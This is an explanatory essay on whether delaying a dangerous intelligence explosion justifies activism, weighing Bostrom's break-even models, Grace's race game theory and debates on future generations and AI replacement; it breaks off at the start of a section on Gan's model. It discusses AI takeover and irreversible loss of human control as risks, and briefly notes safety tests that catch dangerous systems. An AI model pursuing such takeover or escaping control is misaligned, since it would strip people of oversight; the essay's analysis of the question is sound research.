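# Is delaying a dangerous intelligence explosion, even by a day, a reason for activism?

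## What is the argument for delay, and what is the objection?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Only a few thousand people now do the research behind the most advanced AI. If software could do their work, a company could run enough copies at once to equal millions more researchers. Those copies would help build better successors, which would speed up the research again. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes a September 2026 paper whose many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the result could be years of AI progress in months or less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, the United States would have gone from launching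 the Manhattan Project to bombing Hiroshima in three months.

Some leading researchers now think the transition is one to three years away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

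Many people dispute the short forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called the fear of catastrophe within months an outlier even among those who worry about AI takeover. Many of the new forecasts rely on a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which found AI development at Anthropic running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so few outsiders can judge the finding. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far less on real research tasks than the forecasts imply. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a middle position, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The case for delay doesn't depend on that year, because a day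 gained before a transition in 2040 is as long as a day gained before one in 2027. But the date does affect how long campaigners have to work and how much of today's effort will still matter when the transition comes.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Christiano says the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast. He also says that any such number, whether 10%, 50% or 90%, is an opinion, with no quantitative model or set of similar past events to support it. People also define doom differently. Christiano describes a takeover as a world in which AI systems are in control and humans cannot stop them. He thinks this would probably kill many people but would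 be terrible even if it killed nobody.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A 1% chance of saving 300 people has the same expected value as saving three people for certain. Activism means public or political effort to change what companies and governments do about AI: protest, lobbying, campaigning, organising, and funding any of these.

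### The two arguments in premises

The argument for delay has no standard text. Its parts turn up in different essays and conversations, and put together they run as follows.

1. The transition to superhuman AI will probably be dreadful. (Everything else starts from this supposition, and a person's p(doom) settles how far they accept it.)
2. A day without the transition is therefore valuable to billions of people. (Two questions test this: what is a day worth if the danger stays the same, and how much safer does extra time make the transition?)
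3. Activism might bring about some delay. (Does it? And does a campaign gain or lose by telling people that disaster is likely?)
4. So there is strong reason for activism.

The objection is that even if the first premise is true and a day of delay would be valuable, it doesn't follow that any particular person has a reason for activism.

5. One person's effect on the date is negligible. (How much difference can one person expect to make?)
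6. A negligible effect is no reason to act. (Is it reasonable to act on a very small chance?)
7. Someone who expects disaster should expect activism to fail anyway. (Does expecting disaster strengthen or weaken the reason to act?)
8. So even a person who thinks the transition will be dreadful has little reason to campaign.

How a person should decide whether to work on AI risk, and in what way, depends on which of the two conclusions survives.

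The word "dreadful" in the first premise covers a range of outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a string of separate dangers, among them new weapons and a takeover by whichever humans control the AI, alongside possible gains such as much longer healthy lives. They reject the common view that humanity will either be permanently disempowered or be free to let obedient AI solve its other problems. This range matters for the second premise because the value of a day's delay depends on the outcome. If the transition kills everyone, the delay gives everyone another day of life. If it leaves people alive but powerless, the day is worth the difference between life before and life after, which is harder to estimate. If it goes well, people lose a day of the benefits, and some who would have lived to see them may die waiting.

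Pure postponement delays an intelligence explosion without making it less dangerous, while protective delay also lowers the danger because safety research or regulation advances in the meantime. A campaign that aims for protective delay may achieve only pure postponement.

The objection gets some of its force from confusing two probabilities. A person's p(doom) is the chance that the transition ends in disaster, given everything everyone will do. The chance that this person prevents disaster is the chance that it happens if they stay home but not if they act. That chance can be one in a billion whether p(doom) is 10% or 90%.

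So a high p(doom) does not by itself give anybody a strong reason to campaign. But "negligible" is ambiguous. A delay of a thousandth of a second is negligible by the calendar, but across eight billion people it adds up to about three months of life. Whether one campaigner can expect to cause even that much delay is a separate, empirical question. Premise 7 also combines the belief that the transition will probably go badly with the belief that nobody can do much about it, and a person can hold one without the other.

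### Why worried people long left delay alone

Most people who feared AI did not campaign from the start against building it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) described a community that had spent about 15 years trying to design a safe superintelligence but dismissed stopping a dangerous one as too ambitious. Katja Grace, who ran surveys of AI researchers, acknowledged that she was describing the community only from her own perspective. She collected the reasons people had given her for not trying to stop dangerous AI, and answered most of them.

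One reason for not trying to slow AI was the fear that if American safety advocates slowed only their own country, or the most careful companies, more reckless builders would get there first. Coordinating the whole world looked hopeless. Many AI researchers were also friends of the people worried about AI, who felt that agitating against their work would be a betrayal. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes had predicted that regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, thought it would be futile for the careful laboratories to hold back, because Facebook's laboratory would then destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace also suspected less respectable motives, including the hope of living to see the benefits, a dislike of sounding like a Luddite, and a habit of picturing sabotage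 or terrorism whenever anyone mentioned slowing AI down.

Grace answered that last habit with a list of undramatic alternatives. People could lobby laboratories to agree on when to pause, persuade funders to move money to safer research, restrict the supply of computing power, or help worried researchers to organise. She also argued that societies commonly hold back technologies, as they have with human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research, sometimes with great harm. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. These cases are good evidence that valuable technologies can be slowed, but weaker evidence for activism, because Grace does not separate what campaigners achieved from what regulators, professional ethics or distaste would have done without them.

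On rivals she used some simple game theory. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In a second version, which she calls the suicide race, any building at all destroys everything, so both players lose their ten units and a builder loses the cost too. A third version gives even odds of each. The payoffs to one player are these:

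| Choices | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| You build, the other does not | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| The other builds, you do not | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, building is better in the arms race and worse in the suicide race. At even odds, the best move is to copy the other player. On her numbers, if the probability of doom is *d* and the other player holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*d* and holding back is worth 0. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*d* and holding back is worth −10. A player should therefore always build when *d* is below 45%, never build when it is above 90%, and copy the other player in between.

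Grace says that the payoffs are made up (extinction is not really ten times as bad as paying for research), so the exact thresholds are not meaningful. The dependence on *d* still holds. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain cannot treat the existence of rivals as a good reason to race, although a rival who thinks the danger is small may still do so. Grace also built a richer model in which uncontrolled AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent was racing as fast as possible. The best policy was still to go as slowly as possible, because half of the player's safety work carried over to the opponent.

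She was blunter about whether activism would betray AI researchers, writing that they have no right to endanger the world. Many of them also shared the worry about AI. In surveys, the median researcher put the chance that it causes human extinction at 5–10%. Anyone who still feared damaging the friendship with researchers could leave the campaigning to people outside the safety community.

Grace's reply to the futility argument comes closest to the objection above. She suggested that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force that isn't zero as overwhelming, and any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all. But one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to be spent on something useful. Politics and public opinion also shift in a year, as public opinion did in February 2020. This is an argument for protective delay, because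 Grace is counting time in which people might reduce the danger. She says little about the value of simply being alive for another year.

She did not resolve several objections. Fast progress now might make later progress smoother and less surprising, and safety research might work best just before the dangerous systems arrive, so it would be better to slow AI then. She thought these could go either way. She tentatively concluded that people should try to slow AI in the near term. She objected more firmly to a double standard, in which people were enthusiastic about tackling enormous difficulties in technical safety but resigned to enormous difficulties in politics.

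### What changed from 2023 to 2026

People soon began to discuss the subject openly. Open letters in 2023 raised the idea of a pause and the risk of extinction in public, and by the end of 2026 the leading companies had paused or postponed some of their own work. The September 2026 paper that GovAI summarises recommends that policymakers develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, including a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and international agreements to pace progress. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote it, and they are the sort of people Grace's acquaintances had been afraid to offend. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that on November 30 both companies called for limits on AI that could outpace human understanding and control. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*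 (2026), Christiano called that month for a pause in frontier AI progress until security and safety research catch up.

The worry about rivals has held up better than the worry about friends. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a slower pace but still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cited an expert who thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sees the same rivalry as a reason to pause. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that an offer to negotiate is serious.

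## What is a day of delay worth if the danger stays the same?

If the transition to superhuman AI comes a day later, the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today get another 8.2 billion days of ordinary life in total, or about 22 million years. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everybody can count all of that time as a gain. Anyone less sure also has to consider the roughly 170,000 people who die each day, because a transition that went well might have saved some of them.

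Enthusiasts for superintelligence made this point early. In May 2001 a participant in an online discussion suggested that humanity might fare better if the Singularity, as many then called the arrival of superhuman AI, held off for a decade or two. Brian Atkins (2001), in *Re: making microsingularities*, replied that 150,000 deaths a day were already a catastrophe, and that ten years of delay would multiply it. Ten years at that rate is about 550 million deaths. Atkins was the director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and his argument depends on the Singularity turning out well. If it might not, how likely does disaster have to be before a day of pure postponement does more good than harm?

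### The break-even probability

Let *m* be the share of people who die each year, *L* the number of years an average person would live after a good transition, and *p* the probability that the transition kills everyone at once. Suppose the transition comes slightly later.

Everyone gets the extra time, whatever happens afterwards. But a few people die while they wait. If the transition had come on schedule, each of them would have had a 1 − *p* chance of living another *L* years, so the delay costs *m*·*L*·(1 − *p*) for each unit of time. Everybody else faces the same gamble a little later, at the same odds and for the same prize. The average person's gain per unit of delay is therefore

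1 − *m*·*L*·(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* = 1 − 1/(*m*·*L*). A delay lengthens the average person's expected life when *p* is above that value and shortens it when *p* is below. If *m*·*L* is less than 1, a delay lengthens expected life at any *p*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives one pair of values for *m* and *L* in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, which corresponds to a constant death rate of one in 40 per year. After a good transition, he assumes people would live 1,400 years on average. This is the life expectancy if medicine kept everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country.

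A death rate of one in 40 is reasonable over a lifetime but too high for a single day. It would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number, because most people alive now are still some way from old age. The actual rate is about 0.76% a year. The choice of rate matters less than the choice of *L*:

| Years of life after a good transition (*L*) | Yearly death rate (*m*) | *m*·*L* | Break-even *p* |
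|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1 in 40 | 35 | 97% |
| 1,400 | 0.76% | 10.6 | 91% |
| 60 | 1 in 40 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 60 | 0.76% | 0.46 | None: delay is a gain at any *p* |

*L* matters so much because a day's delay gives each living person at most one more day, while the loss grows with every year that a good transition would have given the people who died waiting. If *L* is 1,400 years, the people who die in one day could have lived another 238 million years in total, while the living gain 22 million. The delay is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is below about one in eleven. If *L* is 60 years, the dead lose only 10 million years, which is less than the living gain even if success is certain.

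At the actual death rate, a day of delay that leaves the danger unchanged is good for the average person if the expected length of life after the transition, *L*·(1 − *p*), is under about 132 years. Two people who both put *p* at 50% can therefore disagree about whether delay is good because they disagree about *L*. If a good transition brings 1,400 years of life, each day of delay reduces the average person's expected life by more than four days, but if it brings 60 years, each day adds about three quarters of a day.

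The last row of the table slightly overstates the case for delay. The formula uses the same *L* whenever the transition comes, which assumes that success gives survivors the same number of years however long they have waited. That makes sense if AI cures ageing, but Bostrom offers 60 years as the case in which it doesn't. Suppose instead that success added 20 years to whatever time each person had left. A survivor's extra day before the transition would then mean one day less after it, so the delay would be a gain only if disaster followed. The gain per unit of delay would be *p* − 20·*m*·(1 − *p*), and the break-even *p* at the actual death rate would be about 13%. Delay would still look good to most people who worry about AI, but no longer to all of them.

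### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die on the table, but without the operation they face a small risk of death every day, and it adds up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that opponents of superintelligence sometimes make, because a person who declines to play walks away healthy.

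His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Launching gives the average person a 1 − *p* chance of 1,400 more years of life, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore gives a higher life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below 97%. If each year after the transition is also twice as good as a year now, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If a successful launch gives people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold is 33%, or 67% if those years are twice as good.

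The 97% matches the first row of the table because, if the death rate never changes, tomorrow's choice is the same as today's. Anyone who prefers launching now to never launching therefore also prefers it to launching tomorrow. With the actual death rate, this no longer holds. At a *p* between 91% and 97%, the average person would rather launch tomorrow than today, but would rather launch today than never, because most people would live through a short delay but not an indefinite one.

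Bostrom models how long to wait if safety research reduces the danger, and also the case in which it makes no progress and waiting only postpones the launch. In the second case, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best policy is to launch at once at every level of risk he tried up to 95%, and never to launch at 99%. But if people value later years less, at a discount of 3% a year, the best policy is never to launch if the risk is 50% or more. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones and the present 40 are worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. At the actual death rate it falls to about 18%. Bostrom's 97% therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

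In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter also challenged the 1,400-year figure, asking why Bostrom had not chosen a million years, or a billion, since either would favour an immediate launch at almost any risk. (At a million years, the break-even risk is 99.99%.) Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the danger is high. In his fuller models, which include discounting and give less value to each additional year, a very long lifespan doesn't justify almost any risk.

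Another commenter asked who would get the treatment. *L* is an average over everyone, so a medical breakthrough that only the rich could afford would hardly change it. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else benefited, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Nearly any risk of disaster would then make delay worthwhile for the world as a whole, though not for the billionaires.

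Several people objected that Bostrom treats superintelligence as almost the only way to overcome ageing. Ordinary medicine might do it alone, more slowly, and biologists could use weaker AI to speed it up. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. Halving the present death rate, for example, would lower the 91% break-even to 81%. But he notes that progress has been slow so far, and that new treatments take years to reach most of the world.

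People also may not want such long lives. One commenter pointed out that societies give extreme longevity no priority and often regard the wish for it as a neurosis of the very rich. Bostrom discusses a related idea that he calls the "full cup", on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. He thinks people find this plausible because they associate great age with illness and loneliness, which good medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value being alive more than the young imagine, but very weak evidence about the value of living past 800.

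### Which existing people, and which of their interests?

The calculations so far count only people who are already alive. This follows the person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what anyone does. Bostrom adopts this view for this paper but does not endorse it as the whole of ethics.

Even on that view, delay would help some people and harm others, which the average obscures. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a yearly risk of death of about one in 1,400. If success brings 1,400 years of life, then *m*·*L* is 1 for that person, and a day's delay lengthens their expected life at any *p* above zero. For somebody old or ill with a 10% chance of dying within the year, *m*·*L* is 140, and delay shortens their expected life unless *p* is above 99%. Bostrom likewise concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable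 have more reason to want the transition soon. He adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date than the average suggests. So a campaigner can correctly say that delay gives everybody another day, but some of those people would be better off risking an earlier transition.

Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. In a reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one can understand. He also objected that in the surgery analogy, a social planner seemed to be deciding on the operation instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient would still decide, and that an analysis of the trade-offs helps them do so. He also argued that grandparents may accept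 some delay for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was angrier in *Full speed ahead!*, partly because Bostrom had influenced him so much. He doubted that ordinary people would accept a 95% chance of death in 2030, or 20%, or even 1%, in return for a thousand years of life. He thought that insisting they would if they understood their own interests was an unusually dangerous kind of paternalism. He was most troubled that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not demand unanimity, since that would amount to a permanent ban.

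This is a good objection to launching but a weaker argument for pure postponement, because delaying respects people's right to decide only if somebody uses the time to ask them. If the companies launch a year later and still consult nobody, they will still be launching without people's consent, although people will have had another year of life.

One commenter adapted the surgery analogy, pointing out that a 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same life expectancy as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the killing. The gamble seems even worse to anybody who cares about future generations, because 3% of humanity could repopulate the world, while the gamble would probably leave no one to do so. Bostrom answered that he had only shown when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable, and that there may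 be moral reasons to distinguish between actively killing people and allowing technology to advance. I'm not sure how much that distinction matters when the people building the technology know the odds, but the example does show that life expectancy alone can't settle whether a risk is acceptable.

### Future generations

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this discussion took place, objected to the person-affecting view itself. Commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compared the view to the outlook of someone who doesn't care whom they kill to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender of the view replied that many altruists sincerely hold it because they think morality is about helping people,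 not creating more of them.

Habryka's historical argument depends on how many years of life the gamble offers. A 1% chance of 1,400 years has an expected value of 14 years, so a generation with 30 or 40 years left would not have taken it. If the gamble offered a million years at the same odds, its expected value would be 10,000 years, and by the same reasoning that generation should have taken it.

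Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Bostrom observed that voters and governments spend far more on the living than on the unborn, and often leave the unborn with large debts. Habryka pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as evidence of such concern, and predicted that practically any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. These examples suggest that most people have some concern for future generations, but not an overriding one.

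Even a modest concern for future generations can lengthen the delay people should accept, if waiting makes the transition safer. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. When the risk started at 20% and safety research reduced it by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. But the commenter noted that the sacrifice is pointless if safety makes no progress, because future generations then face the same odds.

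The same conclusion follows on the impersonal view, which also counts the lives that would exist only if things go well. Bostrom summarises his 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, as showing that even very long delays can be best in theory if they lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is then worth ten million years of that future, so almost any delay that achieved the cut would be worth it. A delay that doesn't reduce the risk just starts the good future later. If that future has a fixed end date, a day's delay loses only one part in 365 billion of it.

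Other risks can make the loss from delay larger, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity while it waits for AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed this background risk against the risk of the AI transition. As Bostrom describes the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. If safety isn't improving, any background risk is a reason to launch now. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

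When the risk is very high, the two views switch positions. If *p* is 99%, someone who counts only existing people should prefer never to launch, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth less than the 40 years they have. Someone who counts future people may think a 1% chance of a vast future is still worth more than any number of ordinary years without it. They would accept a long delay that improved the odds, but not a permanent one, which would eliminate the chance.

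### Would replacement by AI be a loss?

The impersonal argument for delay assumes that if AI wipes out humanity, the value of the future is lost. Matthew Barnett has argued that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is, should not simply assume this. Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation, and if those systems were conscious, their lives could matter as much as human lives. He compares this to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. He therefore thinks that most people who appeal to *Astronomical Waste* in favour of delay are relying on a preference for the human species.

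Barnett thinks extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but he says an argument about them also has to count what they would gain from faster medical progress. He thinks delay is rational for someone who puts the risk of extinction very high, for instance above 50%, and that speeding up is the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts it below about 15%.

He also accepts that a utilitarian case for delay is possible, since AI systems might have no experiences, cause enormous suffering, or care less about well-being than humans do. But he complains that advocates of delay seldom provide evidence for any of these possibilities.

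One critic replied that Barnett had the burden of proof backwards, because it is a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, and calling doubters speciesist doesn't support it. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could just as well be worth much more as much less, so people should suspend judgement. Another critic said that AI systems would probably not care about the things humans care about, and that humans can only work out what those things are by looking at themselves. Barnett asked whose values the critic meant, since one person's values differ from those of their generation, let alone those of the species. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to hear how arbitrary the argument sounds.

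Barnett is right that the asteroid comparison needs an extra premise, but that premise can be quite weak. If the expected value of an AI civilisation is 90% of the value of a human one, extinction loses a tenth of the future's value, which for a billion-year future is equivalent to losing a hundred million years. His argument defeats the impersonal case only if the expected loss is close to zero, which requires the good and bad possibilities to balance almost exactly. People know that humans have experiences but don't know whether AIs do, and this is at least some reason to doubt that the possibilities balance.

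But this dispute matters little for a delay that leaves the danger unchanged. If Barnett is wrong, such a delay has almost no impersonal value. If he is right, only the interests of existing people remain to be considered, and the break-even formula applies to them.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

In the formula, the worst possible outcome is that everyone dies. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought this was a serious omission, because if engineers nearly succeed in aligning AI, or align it to a few powerful people, many people could end up in inescapable servitude. Someone replied that slavery loses its economic purpose once machines do everything better. The commenter answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that history gives little reason to expect them to be kind. Another participant suggested that Bostrom had set such outcomes aside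 along with exotic topics such as simulation theory, and someone responded that fates worse than death "occur every day".

Suppose that a disaster leaves people alive in a condition so bad that it cancels out *S* years of good life. The average person's gain from delay becomes

1 − *m*·[(1 − *p*)·*L* − *p*·*S*]

If the bad outcome is as bad as the good one is good (*S* and *L* are both 1,400 years), the break-even at the actual death rate falls from 91% to 45%. A given probability of lasting suffering is therefore a much stronger reason for delay than the same probability of death.

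But in this formula, the extra term comes entirely from the people who die during the delay and so escape the suffering. Everyone who lives to see the transition gets one more ordinary day, then suffers for just as long as they would have without the delay.

A delay shortens the suffering only if the end date stays the same. If people under a cruel regime die when they would have died anyway, a day's delay replaces one day of misery with an ordinary one. The same is true if the suffering lasts until a distant physical limit, such as when the stars burn out. If it lasts for a set period after the transition, the delay removes none of it. If it never ends, the delay doesn't make the total smaller, although by any given date the victims will have suffered one day less.

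For people who expect lasting suffering, the value of a day's delay depends on facts that nobody can know in advance. If the suffering would last thousands of years, removing a day of it is a real benefit but a tiny part of the whole. They would gain much more by making the outcome less likely.

### Is it enough to put off death?

In a 2025 online exchange, one participant asked whether a pause would be worth having even if it only postponed the disaster by five years. If AI would otherwise kill everyone in ten years, the pause would give people fifteen years instead.

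A sceptic agreed that this would be right for an asteroid, which benefits nobody, but said that AI might cure diseases, so people might lose elderly relatives because of a delay. The sceptic wasn't arguing for reckless speed, only for taking those losses into account. The two were assuming different probabilities. Saying that everyone would otherwise die in ten years sets *p* at 100%, and under the formula all of the extra time is then a gain. If *p* is lower, people who die during the pause lose a chance of living longer, and the value of that chance depends on how long they might have lived.

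A third participant thought the absolute level of risk should decide whether delay is worthwhile. If powerful AI would kill 70% of people in expectation and waiting did not lower that risk, common sense would still favour waiting indefinitely. The participant guessed that the common-sense threshold for not building AI at all is somewhere between 5% and 20% expected deaths, and perhaps lower, because most people dislike risk.

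That guess is far from Bostrom's 97%, and in the now-or-never model the difference comes from how much success is worth. Someone with 40 years left who refuses the gamble at a 5% to 20% risk of death values success at only about 42 to 50 years of present life, not much more than they already have. Participants in the exchange disagreed about whether people behave this way. The sceptic cited heavy spending on health care as evidence that people value staying alive highly. The reply was that societies spend very little on research into ageing, and the sceptic countered that much of ordinary medicine treats the effects of ageing under other names. Spending on medicine is poor evidence either way, because no patient has had to decide whether to risk everyone else's life for the chance of centuries of healthy life.

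## How much safer does extra time make the transition?

Protective delay postpones the transition and makes it safer for everyone who lives to see it. Anyone who expects a good outcome to bring very long lives should usually care more about the added safety than about the extra day. For them, the case for delay depends mostly on how quickly safety research and regulation can reduce the danger.

### How fast must the danger fall?

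Suppose that *p*, the probability that the transition kills everyone, falls by *r* for each year of delay. A survivor's chance of getting *L* more years then rises by *r*, which adds *r*·*L* to the gain from pure postponement. With *m* as the yearly death rate, the average person's gain per unit of delay is

1 − *m*·*L*·(1 − *p*) + *r*·*L*

This is positive when

*r* > *m*·(1 − *p*) − 1/*L*

If *p* is 20%, *m* is 0.76% and *L* is 1,400 years, delay is worthwhile when the danger falls by more than about 0.54 percentage points a year.

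Counting lives gives the same answer. Of the 170,000 people who die on an average day, about 136,000 would have survived a transition with a 20% risk. A day's delay also gives the living 22 million more years, equivalent to 16,000 lives of 1,400 years, so the net loss is 120,000 lives. To make up for that loss, the delay must lower the probability that the transition kills 8.2 billion people by about 15 in a million, or 0.0015 percentage points.

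The threshold falls as *p* rises, because fewer of the people who die waiting would have survived the transition. It is 0.31 percentage points a year when *p* is 50% and 0.08 when *p* is 80%. Research has to remove a larger share of a small danger to justify the wait. When *p* is 5%, it has to remove about an eighth of the danger in a year, compared with one part in 160 when *p* is 50%.

Binder's rule for the impersonal view compares the proportional rate of safety improvement with the yearly background risk. When *L* is very large, the condition above becomes *r*/(1 − *p*) > *m*, and Binder's rule is the same except that the background risk replaces *m*. If that risk is 0.1% a year and *p* is 20%, the danger has to fall by only 0.08 percentage points a year to justify waiting, about a seventh of what the person-affecting view requires. If research removed a tenth of the danger each year,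 someone following the rule would launch once the danger was down to about 1%, or about 9% if the background risk were 1% a year.

*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives a simpler test, by which delay tends to lower total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined and to raise it otherwise. But the size of the danger isn't enough to settle the question, because Binder's rule also depends on how fast the danger is falling.

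### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining danger every year, then finds the launch date that gives the average person the longest expected life. This is the date on which the condition above stops holding. With his death rate of one in 40 a year and 1,400 years of life after success, the best waits are these:

| Danger removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
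|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. If research removes 99% of the danger in a year, little is left to remove, and waiting longer only means that more people die. If it removes 1% a year from a 50% risk, the danger falls by half a percentage point in a year while 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived the transition. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, when research reduces the danger fast enough to be worth waiting for but still takes a long time.

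The rate of progress also determines how much danger remains at the best launch date. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula puts that date at the point where the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 80%. If progress cuts the risk by 50% a year, the remaining risk at launch is about 3%.

These numbers depend heavily on the death rate. At the actual rate of 0.76%, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 11 years, with a 6% risk at launch. The wait for people alive today should fall between the two, because Bostrom's death rate is too high for them now, but their actual rate will rise as they age. The eight-month wait also depends on other assumptions. With a 3% discount rate, it becomes 2.6 years. If life after the transition is also twice as good, Bostrom would launch at once, but if people value each additional year of life a little less than the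 one before, he would wait about a year.

### Before or after the dangerous system exists?

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the future into two phases. The first lasts until somebody could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he defines loosely. The second is a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it fully. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Once they have AGI, they can test the system itself, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to help with research.

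Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, with very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then fairly rapid progress for about a year. Once researchers have solved the easier problems, he expects progress to fall back to roughly its earlier rate for several years, then become very slow. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause in these models lasts between a few months and a few years.

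If the decision-maker can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it's often best to get there sooner than the default, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The productive period then starts earlier, so fewer people die before it begins.

Bostrom also models safety tests. Researchers run one each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they usually catch a very dangerous system. The best policy in the model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

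This is rather discouraging for campaigners today, because a day gained now falls in the first phase. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. A day's delay then lowers the risk by about 0.006 percentage points. That is four times the reduction needed to meet the condition at the actual death rate, but barely enough at Bostrom's rate.

### Gan's model of a dangerous climb

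So far, we have assumed that all the danger comes at the moment of launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) spreads it over a period of rapid progress, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which might not kill everyone.

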